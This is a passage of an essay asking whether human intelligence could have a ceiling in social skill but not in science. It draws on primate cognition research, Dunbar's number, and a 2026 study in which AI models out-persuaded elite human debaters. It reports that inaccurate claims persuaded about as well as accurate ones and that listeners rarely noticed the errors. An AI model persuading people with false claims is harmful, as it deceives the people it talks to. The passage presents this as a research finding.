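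There are two reasons to think that social intelligence could have a limit that doesn't apply to science and technology. First, if dealing with one another did most to shape our ancestors' minds, evolution may have pushed social skill to a limit without doing the same for skill at physics. Second, however clever an agent is, other people's interests, information and willingness to listen limit what it can get from them, while scientific discoveries accumulate and anyone can check them against the world. This second limit would apply to every agent, including an AI, whereas the evolutionary one might apply only to creatures like us.

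### A ceiling in one domain only

Turing completeness can't explain a ceiling of this kind. Suppose a buyer is deciding what to offer for a house. The input is everything the seller has said and done, and the output is the offer with the best expected result. If a machine can work this out, it is computing a function, just as it is when it finds a chess move or a proof. Premises 1 and 2 of the equivalence argument therefore apply to negotiation and physics in the same way. Given enough time and paper, a person could carry out the computations of a better negotiator or a better physicist.

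Anyone who thinks only social skill has reached its limit needs an argument other than Turing completeness, and that argument won't support the strong claim that humans are already as intelligent as anything can be. Even if we proved that nobody could bargain better than humans do, we still wouldn't know whether something could do better mathematics.

The strong claim is also easy to refute, because it rules out any leap in intelligence and a single exception would be enough. If a mind persuaded people no better than an average salesman but was as far ahead of our physicists as they are ahead of chimpanzees, few people would deny that a leap had occurred. A defender could reply that the mind was only faster than us or had more memory, but that reply relies on premise 3, and the critics' objections to premise 3 don't depend on how persuasive the mind is.

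None of this shows that such a mind is possible. It only means that evidence of a social ceiling is no evidence against it.

### Why are apes so clever?

Humphrey (1976), in *The social function of intellect*, doubted that apes and people became clever by finding food and making tools. He had watched gorillas in the Virunga mountains for two months, and they did little except eat, sleep and play. Chimpanzees fish for termites with sticks, but they learn this by copying each other or by trial and error. People in northern Zaire bring termites up by beating on their mounds, which sounds like rain. Only one person had to discover this, perhaps by luck, and everyone else could copy it. Extra intellect soon stops being useful for such tasks. Humphrey compared this to an English school exam, writing that "Even Einstein could not get better than 100% at O-level".

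He thought living in a group was much harder. An animal has to get on with its companions while competing with them for food and mates. They change their behaviour in response to what it does, so it must look ahead like a chess player.

The animal's rivals also belong to its own breeding population. If outwitting them leads to more offspring, cleverness spreads, and the next generation has to be cleverer still to gain the same advantage. Humphrey called this a ratchet. He expected it to stop when settling social "arguments" left animals too little time to find food.

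If Humphrey was right, the evolutionary version of the reply has a good foundation. For a very long time our ancestors gained by outwitting their neighbours, but not by understanding quantum mechanics. It would be surprising if evolution had reached the limit of a skill it never selected for. Humphrey adds in his summary that styles of thinking suited to social problems affect how we treat even the inanimate world. People have, for example, tried to bargain with the weather by making sacrifices to it. A mind that began with a talent for physics might not need to unlearn such habits.

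But Humphrey's limit isn't the highest possible social intelligence either. His ratchet stops when further cleverness takes an ape or a person too much time, so a mind that settled its arguments in a thousandth of the time could gain from being cleverer still. At most, his theory could show that humans are about as socially clever as it was worthwhile for an animal like us to be.

### Friends or fruit?

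The view that primates evolved large brains mainly to cope with social life is now called the social brain hypothesis. Its best-known evidence comes from the evolutionary psychologist Robin Dunbar. In 1992 he compared the size of primates' groups with their neocortex ratio, which is the volume of the neocortex, the largest part of the cerebral cortex, divided by the volume of the rest of the brain. His formula was

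log₁₀(group size) = 0.093 + 3.389 × log₁₀(neocortex ratio).

Humans have a ratio of about 4.1, which gives a predicted group size of about 148 people. This is the origin of "Dunbar's number", the claim that a person can maintain about 150 relationships. *Why friendship and loneliness affect our health* compares the prediction with the sizes of hunter-gatherer societies, historical villages, businesses and personal networks.

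If the formula is right, doubling the neocortex ratio would make the group more than ten times as large. A mind with a larger neocortex should therefore be able to maintain relationships with far more people than we can, so the formula gives no reason to expect a ceiling at the human level.

The formula is much less certain than the famous number suggests. *Whatever you want* (Wartel, Lindenfors and Lind, 2019) tested every combination of six possible influences on brain size, using data from 40 primate species. Body size alone explains more than 90% of the differences in brain size between primates, which leaves little for the other influences to explain. For the whole brain, the number of females in a group was statistically significant in only 4 of the 32 combinations that included it, while the amount of fruit in the diet was significant in 26. For the neocortex alone, the number of females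 was significant in all 32 and fruit in none.

Dunbar's number fell from 150 to 22 when it was recalculated with more data and an allowance for how closely the primate species are related. The 95% interval ran from a millionth of a person to about 310 million people, so we can learn almost nothing from the estimate about the size of human groups.

Later work hasn't settled whether social life or diet better explains primate brain size. Grabowski, Kopperud and colleagues (2022) find that both matter, in *Both Diet and Sociality Affect Primate Brain-Size Evolution*. Dunbar (2026), in *Evolutionary lags in the primate brain size/body size relationship revisited*, still connects bigger brains with bigger groups, but finds that brains could grow significantly only in species that ate more fruit. According to *Socioecological complexity in primate groups and its cognitive correlates*, animals in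 large groups face more competition, travel further and have more companions to learn from, so a link between group size and brain size could reflect any of these. *Ecological not social factors explain brain size in cephalopods* finds no link between brain size and social life in octopuses, squid and their relatives.

The evolutionary version of the reply can survive most of this, because quantum mechanics is different from both gossip and finding ripe figs, whichever our ancestors needed their brains for. A more serious problem is that selection for one skill can improve others. *Cognitive differences between orang-utan species* (Forss, Willems and colleagues, 2016) compared two kinds of orangutan living in similar conditions in zoos. Sumatran orangutans, which are more sociable in the wild, solved problems better than the more solitary Bornean ones. The paper's explanation is that selection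 for learning from others also improved the ability to learn alone. If social life gave our ancestors a general ability to learn, a limit on that ability would affect physics as well as gossip.

### Toddlers against chimpanzees

One way to find out whether the two kinds of skill can vary independently is to test humans and apes on both. For *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition* (2007), Herrmann, Call and colleagues gave the same 16 tasks to 105 German children aged two and a half, 106 chimpanzees and 32 orangutans. The apes lived in sanctuaries or a care centre in Africa and Indonesia. The children could already talk but were years away from school, so they had learned little of their culture's knowledge about numbers or machines.

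Ten tasks dealt with objects. For example, participants had to track a reward while somebody moved it, judge which of two amounts was larger, or choose a tool that would work. The other six tasks dealt with people, and participants had to copy a solution, use or understand gestures, follow someone's gaze, or work out what someone was trying and failing to do. The table shows the percentage of correct responses.

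| | Children | Chimpanzees | Orangutans |
|---|---|---|---|
| All physical tasks | 68 | 68 | 59 |
| Finding a hidden reward by its noise | 85 | 61 | 56 |
| Using a stick to get a reward | 23 | 74 | 38 |
| All social tasks | 74 | 36 | 33 |
| Copying a demonstrated solution | 86 | 10 | 7 |
| Working out what someone intends | 85 | 59 | 56 |

The children matched the chimpanzees on the tasks about objects but scored twice as high on the tasks about people. If humans differed from apes only in having more general intelligence, the children should have led by similar amounts on both. Herrmann and colleagues infer that humans evolved special skills for learning from others, and that we acquire most of our other unusual abilities by using those skills to learn what people in our culture already know.

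This fits the evolutionary version of the reply very well. If our inborn ability to reason about objects is roughly a chimpanzee's, and everything from arithmetic to nuclear physics comes from teaching, it would be very surprising if that ability were the best possible. But this also suggests that we owe our science to our social skills, which makes it harder to claim that only one of them has a limit.

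Nearly two-thirds of the children's lead over the chimpanzees on the social tasks comes from the copying task, which gave each participant only three attempts. Without that task, the lead would shrink from 38 percentage points to about 20. The researchers also note that the children did better than the apes at working out hidden causes, for example when they used noise to find a reward. Humans may therefore have a special talent for understanding hidden causes, and other people's thoughts may be only one example of such causes. If so, the study found a single talent that serves both social life and science.

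Leavens, Bard and Hopkins (2017), in *The mismeasure of ape social cognition*, object to comparing the children with the apes. The children had seen people point at things every day of their lives, while most of the apes had not had a comparable upbringing. Only the apes took the tests in cages. The apes were 3 to 21 years old, all older than the children. In an earlier study, they say, apes from human homes understood pointing about as well as children did, but the researchers had averaged their scores with those of other apes.

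Herrmann and colleagues anticipated part of this criticism. They say earlier studies with the same social tasks gave no sign that it matters whether apes deal with a human or another ape, and their apes were bolder than the children in new situations. Neither point addresses upbringing. Still, the criticism casts more doubt on the size of the social gap than on the result most important to the reply, that the children did no better than chimpanzees with objects. Any advantage the children had from a comfortable testing room should have helped them on those tasks too.

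Later researchers gave versions of these tasks to other animals. The titles of *Old World Monkeys Compare to Apes in the Primate Cognition Test Battery* and *Ravens parallel great apes in physical and social cognitive skills* give their main results. A raven's brain weighs about as much as three sheets of paper, so either brain size matters much less than people assume or the tasks are too easy to show what a larger brain can do. If the tasks are too easy, a draw between toddlers and chimpanzees would also be weaker evidence of equal ability than it seems.

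### James Miles's two ceilings

In *We're as Smart as the Universe Gets* (2024), Miles argues for a human ceiling without mentioning Turing machines. He thinks evolution runs into two limits.

The first comes from living in groups. Clever animals are better at cheating each other, and cheating is easier to contain in a small group, so clever mammals tend to live in smaller groups. Miles gives baboons up to a couple of hundred companions and chimpanzees rarely more than a hundred. But advanced thought needs writing, scholarship and a complicated division of labour, which need very large groups. Nearly every species is therefore stuck well below our level. (This is close to the opposite of Dunbar's formula, in which larger brains go with larger groups.)

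Humans got past this limit through language, which Miles, following the biologist John Maynard Smith, counts as one of only eight major transitions in the history of life. The second limit follows from getting past the first. Once culture holds groups together, Miles says, natural selection has nothing left to act on, so it can't make anyone cleverer. He argues that the same must happen to any species that gets this far, and concludes that aliens will have an average IQ of around 100, however old their civilisation is.

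In Philosophy Now's *Letters*, Paul Buckingham and Heather Waite both object that selection still works on individuals, because clever people are more likely to do well in a complicated world and so to attract a mate. Buckingham adds that average IQ scores have risen by at least thirty points in a century, and that people differ so much in intelligence that it isn't clear whose is supposed to be the limit.

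The rise in scores wasn't genetic, so it doesn't show that selection is still at work. Selection also doesn't necessarily favour clever people. In 2017, Augustine Kong and colleagues reported that Icelanders with more of the genetic variants linked to long schooling had slightly fewer children. This counts against Miles, since selection evidently still has genetic variation to act on, but also against the letter writers, who expected selection to favour intelligence.

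Buckingham's last objection is the best one. IQ tests are scaled so that the average is 100 and about one person in 31,600 scores above 160. That is roughly 250,000 of the world's eight billion people, and at least some of the difference between them and everyone else is genetic. Miles gives a reason why evolution might never produce a species with an average at that level, but he doesn't show that such a species couldn't exist. His limit also applies only to minds that evolve naturally. Engineers can go on improving a machine whether or not natural selection would favor the changes.

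Miles concedes that aliens might be far ahead of us technologically while being no cleverer than characters in a reality television show. He therefore accepts part of the reply, since he thinks a species can reach a limit on intelligence without reaching a limit on what it can build. But he doesn't claim that the aliens would be better scientists, and people exactly like us could get that far ahead with an extra million years of discoveries. His concession is therefore compatible with the strong claim.

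### When does skill stop helping?

The second version of the reply doesn't depend on how minds evolved. Suppose the seller of a house won't take less than £200,000 and the buyer won't pay more than £220,000. Even the best negotiator can gain at most £20,000 by haggling, and an average one who splits the difference gets £10,000.

Rock, paper, scissors is an even clearer example. If your opponent picks at random, you will win a third of the time, lose a third and draw a third. A child who plays "rock" every time will do as well as a superintelligence would, because neither can predict the opponent's next move.

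The value of social skill also depends partly on how skilled other people are. If everyone became twice as good at bargaining, buyers as a group would gain nothing, because sellers would have improved just as much. Medical skill is different, since people would live longer if everyone got better at it. Discoveries such as penicillin also remain available once someone has made them, whereas a negotiator has to start again with each new person. And scientists can find out whether they were right, while Humphrey describes the evidence in social life as "ephemeral, ambiguous and liable to change".

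These are real differences, but the limit in each example applies only to one situation. A better negotiator might find a buyer who will pay £300,000, or convince the first buyer that the neighbourhood is about to improve. A socially intelligent agent can change other people's interests and their willingness to listen.

Technology has fixed limits too. No engine that takes in heat at 600 kelvin and releases it at 300 can turn more than half of that heat into work, however clever its designer. The designer can get round this by burning the fuel at a higher temperature or using solar cells instead, much as the negotiator can look for another buyer. Discoveries also get harder to make. In 2020, Nicholas Bloom and colleagues estimated that doubling the number of components on a computer chip every two years took more than eighteen times as many researchers as it had in the early 1970s.

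So returns diminish in both domains, and the second version of the reply works only if the ways around the limits run out sooner in social life. There is some reason to think they do. Persuaders compete for the attention of about eight billion people, each awake for about sixteen hours a day. Mathematics has no such shortage, since there are infinitely many theorems.

### Debating champions against AI

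If human experts were already close to a limit on persuasion, it should be hard for an AI to beat them. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) tested this in four experiments with 6,923 listeners and 18,978 conversations.

In the first three, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text message, typically for about 14 minutes, and then rated their agreement again. Nobody told them whether their partner was a person or an AI. The researchers compared the change in their ratings with the change among people who had chatted with an AI about something neutral.

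The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, 4 of them world champions. They helped choose the proposals, spent about eight hours on paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The AI persuaders were models from four companies and were told to focus on giving information.

| Human persuaders | Increase in listeners' agreement | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
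| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Best online workers from a tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

For the coaching, 43 of the debaters spent two four-hour sessions with a tool that let them talk to the AI, read its instructions and see what it would have said at any point in their own earlier conversations. Their improvement was small enough to be due to chance. When Hackenburg and colleagues estimated each human's persuasiveness separately, none was more persuasive than the AI.

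In the fourth experiment, listeners could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The canvassers came from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years. Compared with a neutral chat, a conversation with one of them increased the average donation by 6.6 pence, while a conversation with the AI increased it by 21.3 pence.

Human experts were therefore not at the limit, but the AI's lead depended on how much and how fast it wrote. The debaters took a minute and a half to write a message of about 54 words, while the AI wrote 294 words in less than a second. When the researchers made the AI write about as briefly and slowly as the debaters, its lead over the coached debaters fell to zero.

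This is what proponents of the equivalence argument would expect, since they have always conceded that another mind could be faster. It also supports the second version of the reply, because once speed and length were equal, none of the AI's other advantages made a measurable difference. Skill made only a modest difference among humans too. World-class debaters moved people less than four points further than random online workers did, and nobody would expect such a small gap between grandmasters and random people at chess.

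A tie between two persuaders is far from proof of a limit, since both may have been equally far below it. The models in the study were all older than GPT-6 Astra, and they followed a single strategy, which someone may improve on.

The best clue about a limit is the number of factual claims per conversation. The unrestricted AI made about 37 and the slowed-down AI about 12. Across all the groups, persuasiveness rose roughly with the logarithm of this number, so tripling the claims adds about four points. Tripling them again would add another four, but the AI would have to make about 111 claims in 14 minutes, or one every seven or eight seconds. People can only read so fast, so their attention could limit even a perfect persuader, though this is a guess because no experiment has gone that far.

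Two other results support the second version. First, the effects faded. When the researchers asked 2,782 of the listeners again after five to ten months, the AI's effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9 and the humans' effect was no longer detectable. A proof, by contrast, would still have been valid after that time. Second, inaccurate claims persuaded people about as well as accurate ones, and listeners who heard more false claims were hardly more likely to think that their partner had made things up. Persuasion can therefore succeed despite factual errors, while errors in an engineer's calculations may cause a bridge to collapse.

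The study covers only text messages between strangers, and its listeners were volunteers. The researchers point out that an experienced politician or negotiator, or an old friend of the listener, might have done better than the people they tested. In a face-to-face conversation, an AI couldn't deliver nearly 300 words before someone interrupted.

### A mathematics test that ran out of questions

The evidence from mathematics looks very different at first. Tier 4 is the hardest part of FrontierMath, Epoch AI's collection of difficult mathematical problems, and its problems would take specialists days or weeks. QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (September 2026) reports that the best score was about 5% at the launch in July 2025. By September 2026, GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6%. It then solved the last problem that no AI had solved, and Epoch AI declared that the test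 could no longer distinguish between the best models.

The two scores come from different sets of problems. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* explains that a revised set of 43 problems replaced the original 50 in June 2026, as part of an update that dealt with errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems. A correct answer is marked wrong if the answer key is wrong, so some of the improvement may be due to the corrections. They can't account for much of it, because even if 42% of the original Tier 4 problems had been impossible to get right, the best model in July 2025 would have solved only about 9% of the rest.

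The mathematics scores hit a ceiling because nothing can score more than 100%. The test was too easy to show the model's limit, just as Humphrey's O-level was too easy to measure Einstein. The same model solved only two of the 68 open Erdős problems in its official run, so plenty of harder mathematics remained. These results therefore don't show that AI has a low ceiling in persuasion and none in mathematics.

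The persuasion study doesn't track progress over time, but it notes that earlier AI systems were no more persuasive than people on average, and that a system from 2021 couldn't match professional debaters. AI has therefore improved quickly in both domains, and there is no common scale for comparing a few points of agreement with a solved problem. Neither result shows a limit on what minds can do, though the persuasion study suggests what one might look like.

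### Can anyone do science alone?

Both versions of the reply assume that science and social life are separate enough for one to have a limit without the other. Much of the research on what anthropologists call the "collective brain" suggests they aren't. On this view, new technology comes less from individual geniuses than from many people who copy, combine and slightly improve each other's ideas.

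In 2010, Michelle Kline and Robert Boyd compared the fishing tools of ten Pacific island societies around the time Europeans arrived. Malekula, with about 1,100 people, had 13 kinds of tool, while Hawaii, with about 275,000, had 71. Hawaiians were presumably no cleverer than Malekulans, but there were more of them to have ideas and more experts to learn from. Ten societies is a small sample, and large islands may also have had more kinds of fish to catch.

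Experiments avoid that problem. In 2014, Michael Muthukrishna and colleagues asked people to recreate a complicated picture with image-editing software and then pass on instructions to the next "generation". After ten generations, those who could learn from five predecessors were much better at recreating the picture than those who could learn from only one.

The physicist Seth Lloyd makes a similar point about our whole species in *Communal Intelligence* (2019). He says that humans are effective because of their communal intelligence rather than their individual intelligences. He stresses the number of possible interactions, which grows roughly with the square of the population. Ten people can form 45 pairs, and a hundred can form 4,950.

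If this is right, a limit on social intelligence could hold science back. A brilliant physicist who can't explain her ideas, judge whom to trust or keep a laboratory running may achieve little. Even a correct discovery can fail for social reasons. In 1847, Ignaz Semmelweis had doctors at a Vienna maternity clinic wash their hands in chlorinated lime. The death rate among mothers fell from about 18% in April to about 2% in June, but many of his colleagues rejected his explanation for years.

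But the social skills that science needs aren't the ones most likely to have a low limit. Someone selling a house has an interest in not being persuaded, while two colleagues who both want to know whether a proof works have no reason to resist persuasion, and either can check the proof. An AI might need even less social skill for research, because a thousand copies of it could start with the same goals and knowledge and wouldn't have to win each other over. The copies might still make the same mistakes, since copies of one mind are poor critics of each other, but the cause would be their lack of variety rather than a lack of social skill.

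Technology can also make persuasion unnecessary. Semmelweis needed other doctors to agree with him because they had to wash their own hands. Someone who invents a better battery needs only a few customers, and someone who invents a better weapon may not need anybody's agreement. A mind with an ordinary human's social skills and far greater technological ability could therefore still have a great deal of influence.

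### One ability or two?

Deutsch would probably reject the distinction between social and scientific intelligence. In his view, people understand anything, including each other, by guessing at explanations and criticising their guesses. A man who wonders why his sister is angry and an astronomer who wonders why a planet is off course are doing the same kind of thing. If the ability to explain has no limits, social intelligence has none either, so the reply starts from a false premise.

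This is a fair objection to the evolutionary version, which depends on social understanding having its own limit. It has less force against the version about tasks. Deutsch's claim that people can explain anything doesn't imply that they can persuade anyone to do anything. Someone can understand a seller perfectly, including that she won't take less than £200,000, and still not get the house for £199,000.

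Deutsch also has trouble explaining why some excellent mathematicians find other people baffling, while some people who understand others easily never learn algebra. He would say, as he did when Patel asked him about differences in ability, that they have different interests and have learned different things. That may be part of it, but toddlers who match chimpanzees on tasks with objects and outdo them on social tasks haven't had long to develop an interest in either. Since he accepts that software can be genetic, he could answer that toddlers are born with different programs for the two and can improve both later. But then humans start with separate abilities of very different quality, and he needs his general rule about unexplained limits to show that neither will ever fall short.
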